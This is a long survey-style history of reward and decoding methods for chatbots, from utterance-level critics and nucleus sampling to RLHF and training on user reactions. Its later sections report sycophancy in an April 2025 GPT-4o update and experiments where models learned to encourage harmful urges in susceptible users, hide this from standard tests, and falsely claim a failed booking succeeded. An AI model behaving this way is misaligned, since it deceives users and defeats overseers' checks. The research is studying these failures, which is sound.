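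Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, changed it. Their method has no hidden code. It makes the estimates of future reward at the level of utterances and leaves the choice of words to ordinary policy gradients. A network called the critic learns the value Q(s, a) of giving the whole utterance a in conversation s, with the target

$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s')$$

where s' is the conversation after the other side has answered and V is its average value under the current policy. The words of the utterance then share a single reward, the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better this utterance is than the model's usual one. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a token-level critic's error in the advantage is larger by a factor of γ√L, where L is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, the factor is 7.6.

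One test of ArCHer was Twenty Questions, where the program has to identify one of 157 words and loses a point for every turn without the answer. Token-level PPO needed more than 100,000 sample games to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Some of that gain comes from reusing old games, which PPO discards. ArCHer's advantage was smaller with a fixed set of recorded games, where it scored −14.1, against −15.4 for imitating the best games. Most experiments used a model with about 100 million parameters, and one used a model with 7 billion. The tasks were games and online shopping, partly because testing dialogue would have required costly user studies. Later projects that adopted the two-level description include *ATPO* (2026), which applied it to medical dialogue.

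ArCHer also beat a method that kept its language model frozen and used an utterance-level critic to choose among five candidate replies. That method improved faster at first but often ended up worse, probably because it could only choose among the frozen model's replies.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Action Tokens*, left the language model unchanged, citing the bots that had drifted into unintelligible language. Before each reply, a small network, the planner, reads the model's internal summary of the conversation and outputs 64 numbers. A fixed matrix expands these into two artificial tokens, which go in front of the conversation to steer the reply. The planner first learns to reproduce the model's normal behaviour. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the planner, a step that took under ten minutes on one graphics card.

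They tested it in Sotopia, a simulation in which two characters with private goals talk, for example to divide shared property. A large language model scores each conversation on seven scales. Steering raised Llama-2-7B-chat's average score from 3.24 to 3.59, compared with 3.53 for GPT-4. The scores have margins of error of about 0.14 at only 68% confidence, so the lead over GPT-4 is too small to be meaningful, and the gain over the unsteered model is just under two standard errors. The gain was 0.48 with a stronger partner, which is more convincing.

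He, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*, came closest to the original latent actions. Their system finds its codes in recorded dialogues and learns offline which code to choose, while a 1.8-billion-parameter language model stays frozen behind a trainable adapter. In emotional support conversations it succeeded 90.3% of the time, against 81.0% for ChatGPT. Without the reinforcement learning stage it succeeded only 62.3% of the time, so its advantage over ChatGPT depended on the reward. However, the reward for each turn came from ChatGPT's assessments.

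In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) replaced the hidden code with plain language. The model writes a strategy for its turn and then a reply that follows it, and reinforcement learning trains both steps. On Sotopia's ten-point scale for how well a character reaches its goal, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.74 with this format and no training, 8.27 after imitating expert conversations, and 8.78 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 8.19. Imitation accounted for three quarters of the gain. Reinforcement learning on the strategies alone reached 8.63, compared with 8.48 on the replies alone, which supports the old argument that deciding what to do matters more than the wording.

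The reward for the reply also includes a term for low repetition, which falls when the reply shares word pairs with the model's own previous turn. Like the 2016 reward for information flow, it would miss longer loops.

Changing the language model brings back the old failures, even when credit is assigned by utterance. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one model play every character in a conversation. PPO first divided the final reward among the turns, then divided each turn's share among its tokens. In Werewolf, where hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out, training raised their win rate from about 55% to 72%. But one side wins every game however badly its players talk, so poor lines often earned credit, and the models repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages.

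Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 check that every line sounded natural, included some reasoning, followed the correct format and showed no signs of degeneration. A line that failed got a turn-level reward of zero. They began with supervised training on games by human experts and stopped reinforcement learning when too many lines failed the check. They report that training easily collapsed into reward exploitation without these measures.

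## Larger models, sampling and human comparisons replace hand-written rewards (from 2019)

From 2019, researchers made chatbots much less dull without reinforcement learning. They changed how the program picks its words, added adjustable settings for qualities such as repetition, and trained much larger models on more conversation. Researchers still used reinforcement learning, mostly outside chat, with rewards from a neural network trained on people's choices between texts.

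### Sampling without the tail

Li and colleagues considered sampling replies at random in 2015 but decided against it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared random sampling with beam search on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model with 762 million parameters. The model wrote 5,000 continuations of web page openings, each up to 200 tokens long.

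In a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Each time a phrase recurs, the model gives the next repetition a higher probability, so repetition reinforces itself. Plain sampling failed differently, turning the unicorns into cattle that spoke a "Bolivian linguistic thing".

Holtzman and colleagues attribute incoherent samples to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens whose tiny probabilities add up. If the tail holds 5% of the probability at every step, a 20-token reply has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of avoiding it. Nearly two thirds of replies would then contain at least one word that doesn't belong.

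Their remedy, nucleus sampling, removes the tail and samples from the rest. At each step the program keeps the smallest set of tokens V whose probabilities add up to at least p:

$$\sum_{x \in V} P(x \mid \text{text so far}) \ge p$$

For example, a reply might begin with "I" (probability 0.50), "Nothing" (0.25), "We" (0.10) or "My" (0.08), with 0.07 spread over everything else. If p = 0.9, the first three probabilities add up to only 0.85, so the program also keeps "My", drops the rest and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.93. The probability of "I" rises to 0.54. An older method, top-k sampling, always keeps the same number of tokens, which is too few when many words would fit and too many when only one or two would.

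| Method | Perplexity of the text | Texts ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

HUSE combines people's judgements with the model's probabilities, and a higher score means the text is harder to tell from human writing. It penalizes any method that gives most words a probability of zero, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed some of the full distribution back in before scoring top-k and nucleus sampling. The scores are therefore for slightly modified versions of the methods people use.

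The perplexity column is the most useful for explaining dull text. Human writing is far less predictable to the model than the output of beam search, so searching for the most probable text leads away from human-like writing. The same imitation-trained model wrote much better text without that search. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason for excluding the least likely tokens. They proved that dropping tokens below a threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero chance of occurring in human text.

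Holtzman and colleagues also predicted that larger models alone probably would not solve the problem. They argued that people avoid stating the obvious, and that a model trained one word at a time can't easily learn this. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) argues that their remedy, a better way of picking words, does not fix the fault in maximum likelihood training. It also reports that sampling produced poor text in tasks where the input largely determines the output.

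### Settings in place of rewards

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) used an ordinary seq2seq chatbot, trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on PersonaChat, conversations in which two strangers with invented personalities get to know each other. The researchers controlled four qualities of its output: repetition, specificity, relatedness to the other person's last line, and the share of lines with a question. Earlier projects had put all four into rewards.

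One method, weighted decoding, leaves the model alone and adds terms to the score of each candidate word w:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{text so far}) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(w)$$

Here f_i is a feature, such as whether the word would repeat a bigram from one of the model's earlier lines, and λ_i is its weight. A weight of −3.5 multiplies the chance of such a repeat by e^(−3.5), or about 0.03. The other method, conditional training, labels each training reply with its level of some quality and teaches the model to write at the level developers request.

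More than 100 crowd workers chatted with each of 28 versions for six turns and scored it from 1 to 4. The table's first two columns describe replies to recorded conversations, and the scores come from the live chats.

| Version | Bigrams repeated from own earlier lines | Lines with a question | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 46.9% | 80.9% | 2.35 | 1.81 |
| Repetition control | 0.7% | 50.0% | 2.89 | 2.50 |
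| Repetition control, rarer words | 0.05% | 45.5% | 2.99 | 2.49 |
| Repetition control, more questions | 0.8% | 65.7% | 3.07 | 2.42 |
| People | 4.7% | 28.8% | 3.31 | 3.40 |

Repetition control accounts for most of the gain. Ratings varied by about 0.9 from person to person, so with 100 raters the rise from 2.35 to 2.89 is about four standard errors, while the further rise to 3.07 is less than two. See and colleagues conclude that repetition is by far the biggest limit on the quality of such chatbots. Nearly half of the baseline's bigrams had already appeared in its earlier lines, a fault that can't be detected by testing single replies. The best version's raw score matched that of the winner of a 2018 chatbot competition, a model trained on about 12 times as much data.

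Raising specificity by making the chatbot use rarer words also helped, up to a point. Judges who compared whole conversations found this version more interesting than the repetition-controlled one 75.5% of the time, and 84.1% of the time when rare words had a higher weight. At a much higher weight, the chatbot wrote strings of rare words in several languages. Controlling relatedness did not help at any setting, just as the similarity reward had not helped in the hierarchical experiments.

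The question results show why a setting can work better than a reward. Engagingness peaked when about two thirds of lines contained a question and fell to 2.84 when nearly all of them did. A reward for each question keeps rising as the bot asks more, so training pushes towards a question in every line, as it did with the first offline bots. With a setting, developers can choose the frequency of questions that gets the highest ratings from people. The best frequency is likely to vary with the situation. Only 11.9% of raters complained that the bot with a question in 99.5% of its lines asked too many, probably because the task was to get to know each other.

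### Meena and the argument for scale

Google's chatbot Meena is the strongest evidence against Holtzman and colleagues' doubts about model size. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained its 2.6-billion-parameter network on 40 billion words of social media conversation, using only next-token prediction.

"Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" introduced the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA), a measure designed so that dull replies score poorly. Judges mark whether each reply is sensible and, if it is, whether it is also specific to the conversation. In answer to "I love tennis", "That's nice" is not specific, but a remark about Roger Federer is. SSA is the average of the two percentages. Specificity is included because dull replies can easily be sensible. GenericBot, a program built to demonstrate this, answers every question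 with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges called 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot with 762 million parameters. On SSA, GenericBot gets 35% and DialoGPT 51%.

| In free conversation | SSA |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena, full version | 79% |
| Meena, base version | 72% |
| Mitsuku and CleverBot | 56% each |
| DialoGPT | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 31% |

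XiaoIce scored low even though its users averaged 23 turns per session. The comparison is rough because the testers shared accounts and used a limited version, but it suggests that a chatbot can sustain long sessions without reliably giving sensible, specific replies.

Across versions of Meena, perplexity on held-out conversations explained 93% of the variation in SSA. Models that better predicted what people write tended to give more sensible and specific replies. This is evidence against the idea that next-token training necessarily favours empty replies. The result covers only one family of models on one dataset, and Adiwardana and colleagues do not know whether the trend continues at lower perplexity.

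The method of choosing replies still mattered in larger models. Asked "Why do you like the ocean?", Meena with beam search listed variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it" and "Why don't you like the ocean?" The base version instead used sample-and-rank, which samples 20 replies and keeps the most probable one. Sampling answered the same question with replies about snorkelling, Hawaii and growing up in a desert, all much less probable than the beam search replies. Using 20 samples instead of one raised SSA by about 10 points, but using 400 made the replies less sensible, possibly because ranking more samples comes closer to searching for the most probable reply.

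A hand-written rule against repetition then produced most of the remaining gain. About a third of conversations with the base version contained repetition between turns. In one, a user asked whether Meena was lying, and Meena replied four times in a row that it would love to go to Japan. Better sampling raised SSA from 72% to 74%, and a rule that discards candidates sharing a long sequence with an earlier turn raised it to 79%. The 2016 reward for information flow was also meant to reduce repetition.

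### BlenderBot and a minimum length

Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) at Facebook tested how much of Meena's success came from size. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, they trained BlenderBot models with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned them on conversations that crowd workers had written to show personality, knowledge and empathy.

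Their most effective change was to prevent the decoder from ending a reply before it had produced 20 tokens. Judges who compared conversations between two copies of the 2.7-billion-parameter model preferred this version to one with no minimum by 83% to 17%. A minimum of 5 tokens made no clear difference (52% to 48%), and 40 was no better than 20. With no minimum, replies averaged 9.5 tokens, compared with 18.0 for people talking to each other. With the 20-token minimum they averaged 21.3, so the chatbot usually stopped almost as soon as it was allowed to. The people talking to it also wrote more, averaging 16.3 tokens per turn instead of 11.3.

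The table gives the share of judges who preferred each version to Meena, and to a human speaker, after reading conversations with both.

| Version | More engaging than Meena | More human than Meena | More engaging than a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion, no minimum length | 50% | 46% | 21% |
| 2.7 billion, not fine-tuned | 53% | 56% | 36% |
| 90 million | 61% | 59% | 42% |
| 9.4 billion | 67% | 66% | 45% |
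| 2.7 billion, unlikelihood training | 64% | 70% | 48% |
| 2.7 billion | 75% | 65% | 49% |

The 90-million-parameter model with a minimum response length did better than the 2.7-billion-parameter model without one. The largest model had the lowest perplexity but was less engaging than the 2.7-billion-parameter model, which also won a direct comparison between the two by 56% to 44%. The link between perplexity and quality found for Meena did not hold for these models, although Meena's judges rated sensibleness and specificity rather than engagingness.

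Beam search did as well as sampling once replies had a minimum length. It scored 50% to 50% against top-k sampling and 48% to 52% against sample-and-rank. This contradicts the simplest reading of Holtzman and colleagues, that searching for likely text is always a mistake in open-ended writing. In short replies, much of the damage seems to come from beam search's preference for stopping early. "I don't know." is a complete reply in a few tokens, but a 20-token minimum forces the chatbot to add something to it.

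The dull phrases did not go away, however. In 100 conversations the 2.7-billion model used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times, and people used it 6 times in the same number of lines. Roller and colleagues tried to correct this with unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for a set C of tokens that the model overuses:

$$L_t = -\log P(y_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - P(c)\big)$$

With their α of 0.25, an overused token with probability 0.5 adds 0.17 to the loss, and one with probability 0.05 adds only 0.01. This penalty cut "Do you have" to 60 uses and made the chatbot sound more human, but not more engaging. The researchers think their test could not detect the improvement because each judge read short, separate conversations, and a question about hobbies seems fine to someone who sees it once. They also doubt their own result of 49% against people, since the conversations opened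 with "Hi!" and rarely got past small talk.

### A reward learned from comparisons

None of this told developers how to train a model for a quality that they could not write down or set with a dial. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had people compare texts and trained a network to predict their choices. The OpenAI researchers started with a GPT-2 model of 774 million parameters. For each prompt x, a paid labeler picked the best of four continuations. If r is the score that the reward model gives and y_b is the labeler's choice, training maximises

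$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x, y_b) - \log \sum_{i=1}^{4} \exp r(x, y_i) \Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the logarithm of the predicted chance that the labeler picks y_b. If the four texts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the predicted chance that the labeler picks the first is e/(e + 3), or 48%. People had found it hard to give consistent absolute scores, and comparisons were almost as useful as scores in artificial tests.

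The language model π then trains on the reward

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} = r(x, y) + \beta \log \rho(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where ρ is the model before reinforcement learning. This is the KL control objective from the melody and chatbot experiments, multiplied through by the constant c, which is now called β.

The term r(x, y) replaces the formulas for dullness, repetition, sentiment and other qualities. Ziegler and colleagues rescale it to average 0 with a variance of 1 on the original model's text, which makes the meaning of β more consistent than in the earlier projects. If training makes a text ten times as likely, the penalty is β × log 10. With β = 0.1 that is 0.23, about a quarter of the reward's standard deviation.

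The other two terms, β log ρ for plausible text and −β log π for variety, work as they did in the chatbot experiments. The labelers judged only the style of a continuation, such as whether it was cheerful, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. The penalty also keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

Training used the policy gradient method PPO, with no discounting. Runs with the same β could drift by different amounts, so in some experiments the program raised β by up to 2% per step when the KL divergence was above a target and lowered β when the divergence was below the target.

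Labelers preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. For sentiment, they also preferred them 77% of the time to continuations from a model trained on the score of an automatic sentiment classifier, the kind of reward the dialogue researchers had used.

Learned rewards also had flaws. Summarisation models trained on 60,000 human comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. The labelers had been asked to penalise inaccuracy but had no instruction against copying, and they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences. The researchers suspect that the models were exploiting such shortcuts. On one summarising task, the researchers' own choices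 matched the labelers' only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same three steps of comparison, reward model and PPO to summarize Reddit posts. They started from a model already fine-tuned on summaries and had people choose the better of two summaries. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), judges preferred the resulting model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to the wide range of requests users had typed into its interface. Labelers found the resulting models, called InstructGPT, more appropriate than GPT-3 and better at obeying explicit constraints.

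### What the methods share, and who cited whom

| | 2016 chatbot | Offline chatbots, 2019–2020 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Imitation of film dialogue | Imitation of conversation | Next-token prediction on web text |
| Reward | Three formulas | Weighted signals from bot and user | Network trained on comparisons |
| Algorithm | REINFORCE | Q-learning | PPO |
| Tie to the pretrained model | Plausibility term in the reward | KL penalty | KL penalty |
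| Training text | Two copies talking | Recorded chats | The model's own new text |
| Later turns | Up to five, simulated | Recorded, with a steep discount | None |

The pretrained start appears in all three columns, and the policy gradient and the KL penalty in two each, but neither dialogue project combined all three. The last row shows the most important feature lost in the preference work. Li and colleagues had turned to reinforcement learning to reward a reply for the conversation it leads to. In the preference work, an episode is one piece of text, and the objective doesn't account for what the user says next. A labeler can still mark down a reply that would stall the conversation, but only by imagining how it would continue.

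The citations document a narrower influence than the table might suggest. Ziegler and colleagues write that their KL constraint follows the 2017 and 2019 papers by Jaques and colleagues, so the link from melodies and chatbots to language models is documented for that one method. They take human comparisons from Christiano and colleagues (2017). Their introduction lists earlier rewards for text, including BLEU, ROUGE and the melody rules, but not the 2016 chatbot formulas. Pretraining followed by policy gradients was already common by then, and Ranzato and colleagues, whom they cite, had used it for translation in 2015. Ouyang and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues and the summarisation work, and *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues as the seminal one. Citing Jaques and colleagues does not show that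 the later work needed theirs, because the mathematics of the KL penalty was already available in control theory.

### Good replies that are all alike

A reply can be empty, like "I don't know", or it can be informative and apt but nearly identical to what the model tells everyone else. SSA detects only the first problem. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they did not measure diversity, because that requires judging a set of replies and they thought the first reply mattered most. BlenderBot's questions about hobbies are an early example of repetition across users that no single user would notice.

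Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar the answers of more than 70 language models were. They collected 26,000 real requests that allow many good answers and had each model answer 100 of them 50 times. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, with a smaller group comparing it to a weaver, though neither answer is generic in the old sense.

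The same paper suggests why preference training might make this worse. Twenty-five people rated each of a set of answers, and reward models agreed less well with the average rating when the answers were about equally good. Some of that drop is inevitable, because the differences between nearly equal ratings are mostly noise. But even small errors matter under the KL objective. Suppose people like two answers equally, the original model gives them equal probability, and the reward model scores one 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives that answer e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the other.

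Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity figures overstate the effect. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, although they describe this as only a reference for the scale. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues put the typical similarity of such pairs at 0.70 to 0.72, and found that between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so an effect remains, at two to three times the baseline.

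They also found that the time metaphor was one of the least varied of 12 topics. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river, and the rest compared time to thieves, fires, trains and glaciers. Whether that is too many rivers depends on how often people would use the same ancient metaphor, and nobody has good figures. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but dropped them because they suspected that most came from language models.

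When the prompt told the models to be a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many directions the answers spread in rose from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance, so much of the new variety may be in the wording.

Rewarding this kind of diversity in training is harder than rewarding a good reply, because the program has to score a set of replies together. A reward for low repetition covers only one conversation, so it does not encourage the model to tell different people different things. Jiang and colleagues consider changes to the training that follows pretraining a crucial part of the solution, and cite Chung and colleagues, who in 2025 modified this training to get more diverse creative writing. Schaeffer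 and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues did not test whether any change to training makes the answers less alike.

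## Training large language models on user reactions (2023–2026)

A company with a popular chatbot can record what users do after each reply, which paid labelers never see. Jaques and colleagues had used such signals in 2019, and from 2023 developers returned to them with better models and far more data. The 2020 bots learned from about 45,000 message-reply pairs, while the chatbot company Chai Research published its method together with 50 million partial conversations.

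### Keeping users talking

Chai's app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled each recorded reply by what the user did afterwards. In one version a reply counted as engaging if the user went on talking, and in another if the user did not press the button for a different reply. A network with 124 million parameters learned to predict the label. The chatbot, which was about 50 times as large, then wrote four replies to every message and sent the one with the highest score.

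As in MILABOT, the reward affects only the choice among candidates. Picking the best of four can make a reply at most four times as likely, whatever its score, so the probability of a gibberish string could rise from 0.0001 to at most 0.0004.

Irvine and colleagues then gave groups of new users different versions for 30 days. The table compares each version with the chatbot without selection.

| What the network predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
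|---|---|---|
| The user goes on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 points. Even so, of the three signals, the one that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest users. This is good evidence that conversation length and satisfaction are different, as XiaoIce's developers had suspected.

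Users could also rate replies from one to four stars, but 84% of the ratings were four stars. A network trained to predict whether a reply would get four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error, while one trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Ratings seem more useful for avoiding bad replies than for finding excellent ones.

All of these figures measure how much people used the app. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, also evaluated the replies themselves. They trained classifiers on 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot had sent to members of the public, to predict how users would react. For each reply, the chatbot wrote 20 candidates and a classifier picked one. Crowd workers compared the chosen reply with the chatbot's ordinary reply, and a language model checked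 200 replies of each kind for faults. The lead in the table is the share of comparisons that the new reply won minus the share it lost.

| Reaction predicted | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary reply) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
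| Joyful answer of five words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Pang and colleagues think that the controversial replies may have provoked users into answering once more. When the signal is length, a long, angry message also counts as a success. Unfriendly replies rose only from 18 to 25 out of 200, which could be chance, but the joy signal halved the controversial replies, which is less likely to be chance. Pang and colleagues add that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as an injustice or somebody's bad day. The sentiment reward of 2019 had the same weakness.

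### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's AI assistant can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a network on a million examples to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the assistant that were not trained for hearts, the network's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests.

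They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model with the score as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety learned from annotators' judgements. A KL penalty kept the model near its starting point.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% rise means 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

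People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye, then did so again in each of the next two turns. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

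In 2019, a reward for question marks had the opposite effect. Hearts come from people, but they were not necessarily harder to exploit, because training used a network's estimate of users' reactions, as HappyBot's had.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

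OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial by themselves, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changes to memory, and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

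An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose a model can respond to a bad business plan with honesty or with flattery, and is equally likely to do either before training. The primary reward puts flattery 1 point below honesty, and the users' votes put it 1 point above. If the votes have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, flattery is ahead by w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. Under KL control with c = 0.2, the odds of flattery are then

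$$\frac{q^*(\text{flattery})}{q^*(\text{honesty})} = e^{(2w-1)/0.2}$$

The model flatters 1.8% of the time when w is 0.1, 12% when it is 0.3 and 50% when it is 0.5. The primary reward penalizes flattery equally at all three values of w.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its offline tests looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it liked it. This feedback could hardly have revealed the problem, since it measured the same approval as the new reward. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good.

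This is OpenAI's early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the votes from that of the other changes. Sycophancy probably doesn't originate with user votes, though thumbs-up data would add to it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. The tendency to give up an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every checkpoint that had gone through further training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a theoretical paper, explains how errors in human feedback can lead a model to favor agreement over accuracy.

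### Models that single out susceptible users

Some months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how much worse this could get. They used simulated users because repeated trials on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. An 8-billion-parameter language model talked to these users, and a second language model simulated each user's rating of the reply. They then trained the first model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations and repeated the cycle.

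In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and rewarded it for supporting these urges. The model had already had ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users to act on them. In another setting, the chatbot had to book something, such as a flight, with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

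Most people in a conversation like therapy would presumably not reward a chatbot for such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave everyone else proper advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the most reward. The model's responses depend on the conversation so far, so feedback from the 98% shapes how it treats users who sound like them but does little to stop it from encouraging users who sound different.

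Such a model is hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained on users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original.

The researchers decided how the simulated users would vote, so the experiment can't show how many real people would vote that way. The susceptible users' profiles also included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, though Williams and colleagues report the same effect without those hints. The experiment does show that good votes don't necessarily outvote a small number of bad ones, though developers might otherwise assume they do.

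### Complaints, mouse movements and eyes

A vote records only approval or disapproval, but a follow-up request, such as asking for labels on a chart's y-axis, also explains what was wrong with the first attempt. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled by hand every user message after the first in about 100 recorded conversations. They counted complaints, corrections, rephrased requests and praise as feedback. Feedback made up more than half of the user messages late in long conversations, and very little of it was praise.

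Praise was also an unreliable training signal. In a larger sample labelled by a language model, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read some of them and found users congratulating a model for not refusing an improper request. Reinforcing every praised response would therefore reinforce compliance with such requests too.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on the complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, write new answers to the requests that had been answered badly, with or without the user's complaint in the prompt, and trained smaller models on the new answers. These are the scores for one of those models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat conversations.

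| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Replies pushed up or down by the user's reaction | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training with the complaints improved the model's score on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 short questions written by people. The same training left the model worse than it started on WildBench, which uses longer and more precise requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely. The method in the second row, which is the closest to the methods of 2019, barely changed the MT-Bench score and lowered the WildBench score.

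Users also react without typing. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read answers from language models. The workers chose the better answer in each of 695 pairs. Reward models that saw only the text predicted the choice 55% of the time, close to chance, because the answers came from good models and seldom contained obvious mistakes. With mouse and gaze data, accuracy rose to 64%. People spend longer on an answer they like and are more likely to finish it.

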